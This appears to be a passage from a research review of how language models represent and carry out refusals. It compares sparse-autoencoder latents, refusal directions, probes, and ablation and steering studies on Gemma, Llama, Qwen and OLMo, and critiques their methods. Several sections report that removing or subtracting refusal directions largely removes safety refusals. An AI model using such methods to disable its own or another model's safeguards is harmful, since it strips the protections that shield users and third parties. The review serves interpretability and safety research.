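Joad and colleagues measured the core by listing the 1,000 highest-scoring latents for each category and counting those that appear in all eleven lists. They report 878 at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31, about 5% of each dictionary.

These counts contradict the paper's own tables of overlaps between pairs of lists. At layer 20, the lists for over-refusal and CoCoNot's safety requests share only 767 latents, so all eleven lists can't share 893. The smallest pairwise overlaps at layers 9 and 31, 787 and 731, are also below the reported counts. An earlier version of the paper gives 591, 517 and 421 shared latents for layers 9, 20 and 31, which are small enough to be possible. Those counts fall with depth, while the newer ones barely change.

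Even 517 would be a large core. Two random lists of 1,000 latents would share about 61 (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 16,384), while the lists at layer 20 share 886 on average. However, many of the shared latents probably have no real connection to refusal.

If 91 latents are active on an average prompt, the firing rates of all 16,384 latents add up to 91. The scores in a list therefore can't add up to more than 91, and the average score of 1,000 latents can't exceed 0.091. With 32 prompts on each side, a latent with that score fires on about three more prompts on one side than on the other. The real average is probably much lower, because the score compares activations on the same formatting token, where many latents should fire whatever the request.

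There may not be 1,000 latents with positive scores. Suppose 60 of the 91 active latents fire on every prompt. The other 31 would produce at most 31 × 32 = 992 firings over 32 refused prompts, so fewer than 1,000 latents could have a positive score even if none of them fired twice. Latents that score zero would fill the rest of the list, and thousands would score zero because they never fire. If the sorting program broke ties by a latent's position in the dictionary, it would add many of the same inactive latents to every list.

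The stated method keeps only latents with positive scores, which should prevent this. Yet all eleven lists contain exactly 1,000 latents at each of the three layers. The number of prompts used for the ranking is unclear, and more prompts would make it easier to find 1,000 latents with positive scores.

The overlaps themselves look more like padding than like shared refusal features. If the lists captured what the category directions have in common, similar directions should share more latents. At layer 20 they do not:

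| Pair of categories | Cosine between directions | Latents in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete and over-refusal | −0.062 | 849 |
| Incomplete and general safety | 0.127 | 856 |
| Hate speech and over-refusal | 0.609 | 977 |
| Hate speech and CoCoNot's safety requests | 0.876 | 771 |
| Hate speech and crime assistance | 0.917 | 951 |

Over all 55 pairs, the correlation between the cosine of the two directions and the number of latents their lists share is about −0.04. The list for CoCoNot's safety requests shares between 767 and 803 latents with every other list, however close the two directions are. Padding the lists with inactive latents would produce this pattern if the CoCoNot requests activate a wider range of latents than the other sets do, leaving less room for inactive ones in their list.

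Padding would also explain why so few latents are specific to one category. At layer 20, just 231 latents appear in only one list, and 183 of them come from three CoCoNot sets: safety, unsupported and incomplete requests. The hate speech list has three such latents and the over-refusal list has one.

Joad and colleagues found that adding latents beyond about the tenth brought in noise, and the lists from which the core is drawn are a hundred times that long. The evidence does not prove that the lists are padded, however, because the published tables do not include the scores.

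### The highest-ranked latents

Comparing the ten-latent sets would be a better test because those latents have a measured effect on refusals. Joad and colleagues do not publish the full sets, but they describe seven "common" latents, which they say recur regardless of dataset, and thirteen "distinct" latents that appear only in particular categories.

GPT-4 wrote the labels. For each latent, it saw the 20 prompts with the highest activations, with the most strongly activating tokens marked, and proposed a description. It then grouped the latents into at most four themes and revised the labels. These are some of the results:

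| Latent | Type | Source of the prompts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1779 | Common | All datasets | Harmful content creation requests |
| 5176 | Common | All datasets | Evidence-free smear & disinfo |
| 13393 | Common | All datasets | Forced omniscience and false proofs |
| 5958 | Distinct | Hate speech | Ridicule-focused harassment authoring |
| 14854 | Distinct | Humanizing | Time-bound stock-pick advice |
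| 1934 | Distinct | Unsupported | Audio/ASL transcription and translation |

The seven common latents can't all be among the top ten for every category. Five of the distinct latents come from unsupported requests, so that category's top ten can include at most five common ones. Five shared latents out of ten would still be far more than chance, since two random sets of ten from this dictionary would almost never share even one. The ten-latent sets could therefore contain a real core of a few latents, rather than hundreds.

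The labels are an unreliable guide to what these latents do. GPT-4 labels latent 550 "Commissioned public-harm communications" when shown prompts from all the datasets, but "Unsupported modality request" when shown only CoCoNot's capability prompts. Latent 7137 has one label for missing input, another for malware and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and a third for transcribing attached media. Joad and colleagues conclude that the latents are sensitive to context. A simpler explanation may be that these latents fire on almost any request the model is about to refuse. Their top examples would then be malware prompts in a crime dataset and audio prompts in a capability dataset, and GPT-4 would label them accordingly. Showing GPT-4 examples from all the datasets, including answered prompts, would help distinguish the two explanations.

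Some shared latents may also represent the wording of a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* decomposes the refusal direction in a small Qwen model using a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 50 active at a time. The main latents correspond to hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one of them produces "As", the first word of the standard refusal, and the direction has its causal effect through that word. If Gemma opens many kinds of refusal with the same few phrases, latents for those phrases would appear in many categories even if different internal processes led to the refusals.

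Which latents appear important also depends on the ranking method and the dictionary. In the same Qwen model, three ranking methods had only one latent in common among their top eight. Khindkar and Povarova compared two rankings in Gemma-2-9B-IT and found that they agreed on the strongest latents but diverged further down, which is another reason to distrust lists of 1,000. The online post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that a dictionary trained on general text could not reconstruct a refusal direction from a few latents. A dictionary trained on chat conversations reconstructed the direction more accurately and with fewer latents.

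### From specific harms to a general refusal feature

Studies that trace how features activate one another give better evidence of sharing, at least among harmful requests. The most detailed tracing is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb and then for dangerous weapon requests. Those activate general features for harmful requests, which lead to the "I" that begins the refusal.

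Across many kinds of harm, features for particular dangers, such as hacking backdoors, feed into features that fire when a user makes almost any harmful request. The features for particular dangers mostly fire on ordinary text. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. This suggests that the model first learns about many separate harms, and that later training as an assistant connects them to a general "harmful request" feature.

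The general stage itself involves more than one feature. On 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, several dozen features consistently influenced Claude's refusals, and they fell into loose groups by meaning. So even a core shared by all harmful requests could have several parts.

Experiments on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2b-it, show that specific features can cause refusals. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used three prompts that the model answers but is close to refusing. For a prompt about a laboratory experiment, adding an "infectious disease" latent made the model refuse and give a reason that matched the latent. This fits the idea that specific features feed into a general refusal mechanism and also shape the wording of the refusal.

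Other features are shared by several harm categories but not all. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared seven categories, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. It found partly shared features for concepts such as violence, legal terms and consequences, as well as a set common to all seven categories. The paper suggests that a model might move from recognising harm to legality, then to consequences and finally to refusal, but it does not test this sequence.

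Backup features make a core harder to find. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* describes "hydra" features, which activate and take over only when researchers suppress earlier refusal features. Such features would help explain why removing most single directions from Gemma had so little effect. A ranking by firing rate would also miss them, because they do not fire when the model refuses normally.

All of this tracing concerns harmful requests. It supports the existence of a general feature that requests about weapons and fraud might both activate, but it does not test whether the same feature activates when a user asks what dose to give a dog without stating the dog's weight.

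## Do refusals from ignorance or about the model itself work like safety refusals?

Two controlled studies from late 2026 reach different conclusions. Son and colleagues, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals from ignorance with safety refusals. They concluded that a model first commits to refusing, through a shared mechanism, and then specifies the reason. Khindkar and Povarova compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as demands for its system prompt, and favoured the view that separate circuits handle the two. Joad and colleagues' matrix has no separate direction for either ignorance or system-prompt questions.

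It is unclear whether refusals from ignorance or about the model itself work like safety refusals. Changing one kind of refusal often changes another, but estimates of the overlap between ignorance and safety directions range from almost zero to 0.79. The estimates seem to depend more on the choice of prompts than on the choice of model.

### Four versions of one request

Son and colleagues wrote their prompts in groups of four, or quadruples. In one worked example, the user asks how to find a phone number, and only the owner of the number changes:

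| Prompt | Whose number the user wants | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | Refuse, because there is no such number to know |
| Knowledge control | The Library of Congress | Answer |
| Safety refusal | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | Refuse, because the number is private |
| Safety control | The building's management office | Answer |

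This matched design avoids the shared-baseline problem, and any difference between the two refused prompts should come mostly from the reason for refusing.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 candidate pairs of refused prompts on 20 topics, including personal data, forged documents, malware and medical advice. After automatic filtering and the addition of two controls to each pair, 269 quadruples remained. Son and colleagues tested these on six models and kept the 213 for which every model refused both prompts in the pair and answered both controls. Three of the models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. The other three were copies the researchers had trained further, first to decline questions beyond their knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests, so that both kinds of refusal had a known origin.

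The last filter guarantees that there is a refusal to study, but it also selects unusual cases. Models often answer questions that have no answer. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), none of the 50 impossible maths or coding problems in each test drew a plain refusal, even though the models' activations indicated that the problems were impossible. A knowledge prompt that all six models refuse may have some other feature that encourages refusal.

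Some of the refusals that the study compared with safety refusals may have been safety refusals themselves. The filter counted refusals without checking the reasons the models gave, and safety refusals are common on many of the 20 topics, such as surveillance and hazardous chemicals. For example, a model might decline to find Zane Carter's number because it treats him as a private person.

### How much the two directions share

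At each layer, Son and colleagues computed a knowledge direction k and a safety direction s, both of length 1, as differences in means between the refused prompts and their own controls. They then split each direction in two:

- **Common direction:** m = (k + s) / |k + s|
- **Shared part of k:** (k · m)m
- **Knowledge-specific part of k:** k − (k · m)m

The same formulas apply to s. Because k and s are equally long, m lies halfway between them, so the part they share is (k + s)/2. The knowledge-specific part is (k − s)/2, and the safety-specific part is its opposite, (s − k)/2.

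In the invented three-entry model, the two category directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their shared part is their average, (0.3, 0.8, 0.3), and subtracting it leaves the specific parts, (0.3, 0, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0, 0.3). These are exact opposites, so they lie on a single "specific" axis, with one reason for refusing at each end.

The next table gives the cosine between k and s at the layer where it is highest, which is a quarter to halfway through each network. It also gives the accuracy of linear classifiers, called probes, that separate refused prompts from their controls. "Safety → knowledge" means that the probe was trained on safety prompts and tested on knowledge prompts. Guessing would score 0.5.

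| Model | Peak cosine | Knowledge → knowledge | Safety → safety | Safety → knowledge | Knowledge → safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.794 | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama, trained further | 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen | 0.789 | 0.962 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen, trained further | 0.750 | 0.962 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma | 0.711 | 0.962 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
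| Gemma, trained further | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

The cosines are high, and the extra training did not create this overlap, since it lowered the cosines slightly in all three models. Son and colleagues call the shared part dominant and report that its length is 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 for the specific part. These lengths add no further evidence, because they follow directly from the cosine c, as √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2). Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of length 0.71.

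A bigger worry is that k and s may both reflect the same edit. In the phone example, the knowledge and safety pairs both replace a person with an institution. Any difference in how the model represents people and institutions would then appear in both k and s, and would raise their cosine even if the refusals had nothing in common.

Son and colleagues checked whether shared templates explain the similarity. At every layer, activations on the two controls in a quadruple were more alike than those on the two refused prompts, the opposite of what they would expect if the template were responsible. But this check doesn't rule out a shared edit as the cause, because an edit common to both pairs can raise the cosine between k and s however similar the controls are.

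The cosine was also high in Qwen3.5-9B (0.78) and Gemma-3-12B (0.72), and in Qwen3.5-9B with a different set of 125 matched examples based on XSTest (0.76). But if the XSTest controls rely on similar edits, they have the same weakness.

Another result supports a shared mechanism more directly. Son and colleagues trained one probe to separate all refused prompts from all controls, and another to separate knowledge refusals from safety refusals. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. The first probe's AUC was about 0.45 higher than that of a version trained on shuffled labels, while the second probe's was only about 0.11 higher than its own shuffled version. With topic and wording matched, the activation just before the reply contains a strong linear signal for whether the model will refuse, but only a weak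 one for why.

### Why does transfer work better one way?

Probes trained on safety prompts reach 0.80 to 0.86 on knowledge prompts, while probes trained on knowledge prompts reach only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety prompts. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend mostly on the shared mechanism, perhaps because alignment training reinforces a general policy against harmful answers, whereas knowledge refusals depend more on a separate judgement of whether the question has an answer.

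The asymmetry holds at nearly every depth, in both newer models, and when the order of the extra training is reversed. Its explanation is less certain, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so their overlap alone cannot produce the asymmetry.

Another possible explanation is that knowledge prompts are easier to tell from their controls. Probes trained and tested on knowledge prompts score about 0.95, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for safety prompts. In Llama, the probe trained on safety prompts scores higher on knowledge prompts than on new safety prompts.

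A probe needs a cut-off as well as a direction. A knowledge-trained probe might correctly rank unsafe prompts above their controls and still label most of them wrongly, because the cut-off that suits knowledge prompts is too high or too low for these. Low accuracy could therefore come from either a poor cut-off or a poor direction. AUC could separate the two because it ignores the cut-off, but the transfer results are given as accuracies.

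### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues combine these results into a two-stage account. In the early and middle layers, a shared component commits the model to refusing. In the last layers, other components specify whether the reason is ignorance or safety. On this account, the model would be on course to refuse both the Zane Carter and the Sarah Johnson requests well before its activations clearly separated the two reasons.

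To support the late stage, they first took the knowledge-specific direction at the last layer and measured how far the average knowledge and safety differences extend along it at every layer. Both values stayed near zero through most of the network, then knowledge became positive and safety negative.

The signs at the last layer are guaranteed because the reference direction there is half of k − s, so only the layer where the separation appears is informative. Son and colleagues repeated the measurement with reference directions from earlier layers and again found most of the separation late in the network. However, they measured raw differences rather than angles. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, which could explain part of the widening gap.

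They also passed activations through the model's final output step to see how the last-layer directions affected word scores. The common direction raised "sorry" and "regret" and lowered "yes" and "sure". The contrast between the two kinds of refusal separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". This fits the account, but a simpler explanation is that the last layers prepare the next word, so the vocabulary would split late even if the model had represented both reasons much earlier.

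Steering gives some support to the alternative that the reason for a refusal is specified early. Son and colleagues added the category-specific parts of the refusal directions at the peak layer, which is no more than halfway through the network, and published replies in which the stated reason shifted towards ignorance or towards safety. So later layers can use a difference in reasons that is present by the middle of the network. But adding a direction can have effects that the model doesn't normally produce at that layer, so this doesn't prove that the reason is normally specified early.

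The commitment stage has the least direct evidence. Adding either k or s to control prompts made the models refuse more often, with a large effect in the further-trained Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and a weak one in Gemma. Son and colleagues also switched off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, but measured only how activations changed along the directions. They did not remove the common direction and count how many refusals stopped, so that direction could accompany both kinds of refusal without being necessary for either.

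### Harmful requests and questions about the model itself

Khindkar and Povarova studied Gemma-2-9B-IT using three kinds of prompt: harmful requests, such as for help counterfeiting money at home; self-reference requests, such as for the model's hidden instructions or safety guidelines; and ordinary factual questions, such as the speed of light. They used only ten prompts of each kind to find directions, and usually ten to twenty more to test them.

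Two linear classifiers were fitted at layer 20, one to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones and the other to separate self-reference prompts from ordinary ones. Their directions had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees. The exact value means little because there were so few prompts.

Both classifiers used the same ordinary prompts, so Khindkar and Povarova also trained a classifier on harmful and self-reference prompts alone. It classified every held-out prompt correctly. Along its direction, harmful prompts averaged +81.2, self-reference prompts −78.4 and ordinary prompts +2.9. The two categories therefore differ even when ordinary prompts aren't used as a baseline.

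A classifier's ability to separate the two categories doesn't show that the refusals differ, because it could be separating them by subject alone. In Son and colleagues' quadruples, where the subjects match, the probe for the refusal reason did only slightly better than its shuffled control.

The ablation experiment says more about refusal. Khindkar and Povarova ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how much more active they were on each category than on ordinary prompts, and set the top 250 to zero at layer 20:

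| Latents removed | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference questions refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 for harmful requests | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 for self-reference | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Removing random latents changed nothing. Each set of latents therefore mattered mainly for its own category. Joad and colleagues' ablations in the same model mostly did not show this specificity.

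The 35% is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from a word-matching classifier. When a language model classified the same kind of replies, 65% were formal refusals before the ablation and 35% were deflections, in which the model being tested changed the subject or described itself in general terms. Afterwards, 40% were refusals, 50% were deflections and only 10% were neither. On a separate compliance scale from 0 to 5, the average rose by just 0.20 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55). For harmful requests, removing the matching latents raised compliance by 0.85 (0.30 to 1.50), so the loss of refusal is clear only for those requests.

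The model may also have had little to disclose. Khindkar and Povarova do not mention a system prompt in their set-up. If there was none, a reply that the model has no hidden instructions "in the way a program might" is closer to an answer than to a refusal.

Activating a category's latents sometimes made Gemma refuse in that category's style. The researchers set the same 250 latents to their average level for a category while Gemma answered 50 ordinary questions. The harmful-request latents caused 8 refusals and the self-reference latents caused 7, compared with none in 150 trials with random latents. With the harmful-request latents active, Gemma in one reply declined to explain how to learn Spanish because learning a language is "potentially dangerous". With the self-reference latents active, it said that as a language model it could not personally learn a language.

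### Changing the wording while the refusal continues

In their main experiment, Khindkar and Povarova took self-reference questions that Gemma already refuses and added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests. They counted phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" per 100 tokens of the reply. They also tried the reverse, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests and counting phrases such as "as an AI". A push of 1 equals the natural distance between the donor category and ordinary prompts along the direction:

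| Size of push | Safety phrases in replies to self-reference questions | Self-description phrases in replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 1.91 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 | 2.75 |

Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16 safety phrases. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the self-reference questions after the push, and its replies stayed coherent. When asked for its hidden instructions, it now said it could not provide information that might harm others. All ten replies had at least 3.8 safety phrases per 100 tokens at full strength, while half had none before the push, so the change was not due to a few extreme replies. Part of the rise comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the word list included as safety wording.

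Khindkar and Povarova call the reverse effect about ten times weaker and conclude that the harm direction carries both the category and the vocabulary of refusal, whereas the self-reference direction carries mainly the category. But their figures show only a threefold difference, with safety phrases rising by 7.82 and self-description phrases by 2.54. Relative to the starting rates, the self-reference direction had the larger effect, a thirteenfold increase compared with a fourfold one. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the two word lists differ in length and in how common their phrases are.

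In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the harm direction raised safety phrases from 1.72 to 6.37 at layer 12, while the reverse push had no clear effect on self-description. This result and the difference in how strongly the two ablations changed compliance both support some asymmetry.

The way the researchers found the self-reference direction may partly explain this. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, computed a direction from replies instead of prompts, taking the average activation while a model was disclaiming inner experience or abilities and subtracting the average while it was not. At the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, layer 20, adding this direction raised the share of replies with such disclaimers from 75% to 90%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 65%. Gemma therefore does have a direction at that layer that affects "as a language model" wording. The self-reference direction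 was computed before the reply begins, from questions about hidden instructions, so it might capture the subject of those questions and miss much of the direction that affects wording.

### Separate circuits or a shared exit?

Khindkar and Povarova considered two explanations for their ablation results. Two separate circuits could each produce refusals, or two detectors, one for harm and one for self-reference, could feed a single refusal mechanism. They repeated the ablation at layers 9, 20 and 31 to choose between them. They favoured separate circuits because the two sets of latents had different profiles across the layers.

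Removing the harmful-request latents raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 points at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Removing the self-reference latents raised compliance with self-reference questions by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 points at the same layers. But removing the harmful-request latents also raised compliance with self-reference questions, by only 0.05 points at layer 20 but by 0.65 at layer 31.

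Two detectors feeding a shared mechanism would produce that late leakage. An ablation at layer 20 would disable one detector without affecting the other category, while an ablation at a later layer would disable the mechanism that both use. The latents' labels are also consistent with this. At layer 9, the top harmful-request latents represent things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while at layer 31 they represent apologies and safety warnings.

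Khindkar and Povarova attribute the leakage to layer 31 representing the language of refusal rather than the category of the request. This may be right, but it would still mean that different kinds of refusal share a stage that produces refusal language. They could share that stage even though their profiles differ at earlier layers, since a model could detect a question about itself sooner than it detects harm. With three of Gemma's 42 layers tested and about 20 prompts per category, the data can't rule out separate circuits, but they fit a shared output stage at least as well.

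### Why do the accounts disagree?

The most obvious difference is the category. A question about hidden instructions is not a question beyond the model's knowledge, and the two could relate to safety differently. But studies of ignorance and related failures also disagree with one another:

| Study | Models | Prompts compared with harmful requests | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Five models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, plus three further-trained copies | Requests about fictional or unverifiable things | 0.70 to 0.79 |
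| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 | Missing evidence, unsolvable maths, false premises | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Questions about invented things | 0.19 |
| *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* | Eleven models | Impossible maths and coding problems | 0.09 |

*Two Refusals or One?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Aaliyan, found even less overlap between safety refusals and refusals from lack of knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.05 across layers and never exceeded 0.18. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.12 at the layer most relevant to safety. Son and colleagues report a peak of 0.71 in nominally the same model, so the choice of model cannot explain a gap that large.

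The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference either. Son and colleagues report the highest cosine at any layer, which makes the overlap look larger, but Aaliyan's highest value in Llama is still far below theirs. Their peaks also lie between about layers 11 and 21 in a model as deep as Gemma-2-9B, and this range includes layer 20, which Khindkar and Povarova used.

How the directions were computed explains part of the difference with Khindkar and Povarova. Suppose their self-reference classifier differed from the corresponding difference in means as much as their harmful-request classifier did (a cosine of 0.68), and the two differences were unrelated. The cosine between the two difference-in-means directions would then be about 0.252 ÷ 0.68² = 0.54. A second estimate, from the cosine of 0.24 between the self-reference classifier and the harmful difference in means, gives 0.24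 ÷ 0.68 = 0.35. Both estimates are between 0.252 and 0.70.

The remaining possible explanation is the prompts. Itai and colleagues also used matched pairs, so matching a refused prompt with its control is not enough to produce a high cosine. But their knowledge pairs were questions about topics like novels and actors, while their safety pairs were requests for instructions. In Son and colleagues' quadruples, the prompts for both refusal reasons share a topic, a template and often an edit. The published results don't show whether this removes irrelevant differences and reveals the true overlap, or whether the shared edit creates an overlap unrelated to refusal.

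Experiments that change the model's behaviour also give conflicting results. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while refusals from ignorance rose from 82% to 88%, which could be chance. The ablation clearly worked on safety refusals and left the others intact, which is strong evidence against a single direction behind both. Removing the ignorance direction had only a weak effect, so that test doesn't show whether safety refusals depend on it.

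Itai and colleagues, by contrast, subtracted the harm direction while Qwen3-4B answered a question about a film character who does not exist. Without the subtraction, the model said in its reasoning that it did not recall the character. With it, the model named an actress it had made up. Lim and colleagues tested the reverse, and found that subtracting a direction computed only from harmless questions also weakened refusals of harmful requests in all three models. When they first removed the direction's overlap with the safety direction, the effect weakened in two models but did not disappear in any. They describe the two kinds of refusal as distinct but not independent under intervention.

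These results need not contradict Aaliyan's. Subtraction can push the activations further than ablation does, possibly so far that the model answers whatever it is asked. A model could have separate triggers for harm and for ignorance, and also a general tendency to answer or hold back that a hard enough push in either direction would shift.

Ignorance and harmful requests may trigger refusals in opposite ways. Itai and colleagues recount that Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to find a refusal circuit that is active unless features for familiar people or things suppress it. If so, a model declines a question about an unknown person because nothing suppresses this circuit, whereas a harmful request has to activate a refusal. Both kinds of refusal could still share the same final stage.

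### A test that could decide

An experiment to settle this question would use one model and the same prompts for all three kinds of refusal. Gemma-2-9B-IT is the natural choice, since both main studies used it. Son and colleagues' quadruples would need a third pair about the model itself, with a real system prompt for the model to protect. A request to repeat that prompt could be paired with a control request to repeat a paragraph the user has just supplied. The edits would have to vary, and the researchers would need to check that each refusal gave the intended reason.

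They would then compute a direction from one kind of refusal, confirm on new prompts that removing it stops that kind, and count how many refusals of the other two kinds stop as well. Repeating this at many layers would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What removing one category's direction should do |
|---|---|
| Commit, then specify | Stop all three kinds of refusal from the early or middle layers onwards |
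| Separate circuits | Stop only its own kind at every layer |
| Separate detectors with a shared exit | Stop only its own kind in earlier layers and all three in later ones |

Aaliyan's ablation of the safety direction comes closest to this design, and its results are evidence against a shared early step in deciding to refuse, at least for those prompts in Llama. The leakage at layer 31 in Gemma suggests that the two kinds of refusal share a later step that produces the refusal. Running the same ablation on Son and colleagues' quadruples would show whether the high cosine similarity they report reflects a mechanism that both kinds of refusal need.

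## Do weapons, hate, privacy and political refusals differ from one another?

Models represent requests involving different types of harm, such as weapons and hate speech, in clearly different ways, but it is much less clear that they refuse them differently. Political refusals provide the best evidence that one kind of refusal can be separated from the others. Researchers removed most political refusals from an 80-billion-parameter model, and it still refused harmful requests. There is very little evidence on privacy.

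### Recognising harm and refusing

A direction computed from weapons requests could differ from one computed from hate speech because the model represents the two harms differently, because it refuses them differently, or both. To separate recognition of harm from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

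They read the activations at two points, the last token of the user's instruction and the last formatting token before the reply. At each point, refused harmful instructions formed one cluster and accepted harmless instructions formed another. Zhao and colleagues then checked which cluster the mismatched instructions were closer to:

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster just before the reply |
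|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore reflect harm at the first point and the model's behaviour at the second. In line with this, models refused harmful instructions much less often when the researchers deleted the formatting tokens after the instruction.

The average difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the first point gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates can't distinguish them. The researchers instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise:

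| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The last cell is the most informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely for the bomb. Adding it produced "No" instead, which suggests that the direction makes words of refusal more likely whatever the question is. In a discussion under the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that the direction may work in this shallow way.

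The same post suggests that the harm direction varies more with the type of risk than the refusal direction does. This is the most direct evidence that harm type matters more for recognizing harm than for refusing. It also fits Joad and colleagues' matrix, in which the hate speech and crime directions are nearly identical. Those directions come from a formatting token just before the reply.

### Which information affects the refusal?

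A model could recognise many types of harm and still refuse on the basis of one general harm signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for the information that OLMo-3-7B's refusals depend on. The main experiment used 42 matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help handling them honestly.

Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request in a pair to the other and measured how far this moved the model along its refusal direction. The same was done for a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. The copied parts were directions for moral content, computed from material such as stories and fables. An effect of 1 means that the part had as much effect as copying everything:

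| Part copied | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 moral directions | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 moral directions | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 moral directions | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on the harm signal but little on the wider moral content that affects the model's judgments. The refusal figures do level off, but the gap between refusal and judgment is uncertain, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.39 on the closest available measure. OLMo-3 also has few refusals to explain, since it refuses only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one test.

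The result doesn't establish whether refusals differ by type of harm. The harm direction is an average over all the harmful requests and reproduces only a third of the full effect on refusal. Some of the remaining two thirds could depend on whether a request concerns weapons or fraud.

Other model families gave different results:

| Model | What refusal appears to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
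| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Copying moral content had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgment; harm alone had 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than the harm signal, but unclear how much more | Effect of 0.54 for moral content and 0.38 for harm alone, from 19 pairs |
| GPT-OSS-20B | The harm signal | Cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with other moral content; no copying experiment |

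Harm type could affect refusals more in Llama, because requests that are wrong for different reasons could lead the model to refuse in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers, and whether it refuses also depends on that reasoning. Inserting an argument that a harmless request was harmful made the model refuse in 7 of 7 cases, and inserting an excuse for a harmful request made it comply in 6 of 10.

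Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the test in which a harm direction changes a model's judgment. The direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the Llama effect disappeared in a better-controlled version of the test.

### Probing many harm types at once

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows that a linear classifier can identify the harm type from a model's activations. The researchers trained the classifier for ten harm categories on 10,583 harmful prompts, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. On 982 new prompts, it reached an average AUC of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance, with categories ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for identity-based hate.

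All the prompts were harmful, so the classifier could not succeed by separating harmful from harmless requests. But its AUC was already 0.903 after the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Most of the signal therefore probably comes from the words in the request and is weak evidence of how the model refuses.

A study of 55 harm subtypes seems to point the other way. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe for each subtype in Llama-3.1-8B, using the outputs of the attention layers. They found that a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the 55 probe directions in every layer but one. If the directions are equally long and every pair has cosine c, the share of that dimension is

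share = (1 + 54c) / 55,

so a share of 95% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95. That is higher than any cosine in Joad and colleagues' matrix.

The design favours this result because each probe separated ten prompts of one subtype from ten harmless prompts, so it mainly had to learn what distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe can do that without representing the subtype, and using the same harmless prompts for every probe makes the directions more alike. The classifier in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* had to learn what distinguishes one harmful category from another, so the two results are compatible.

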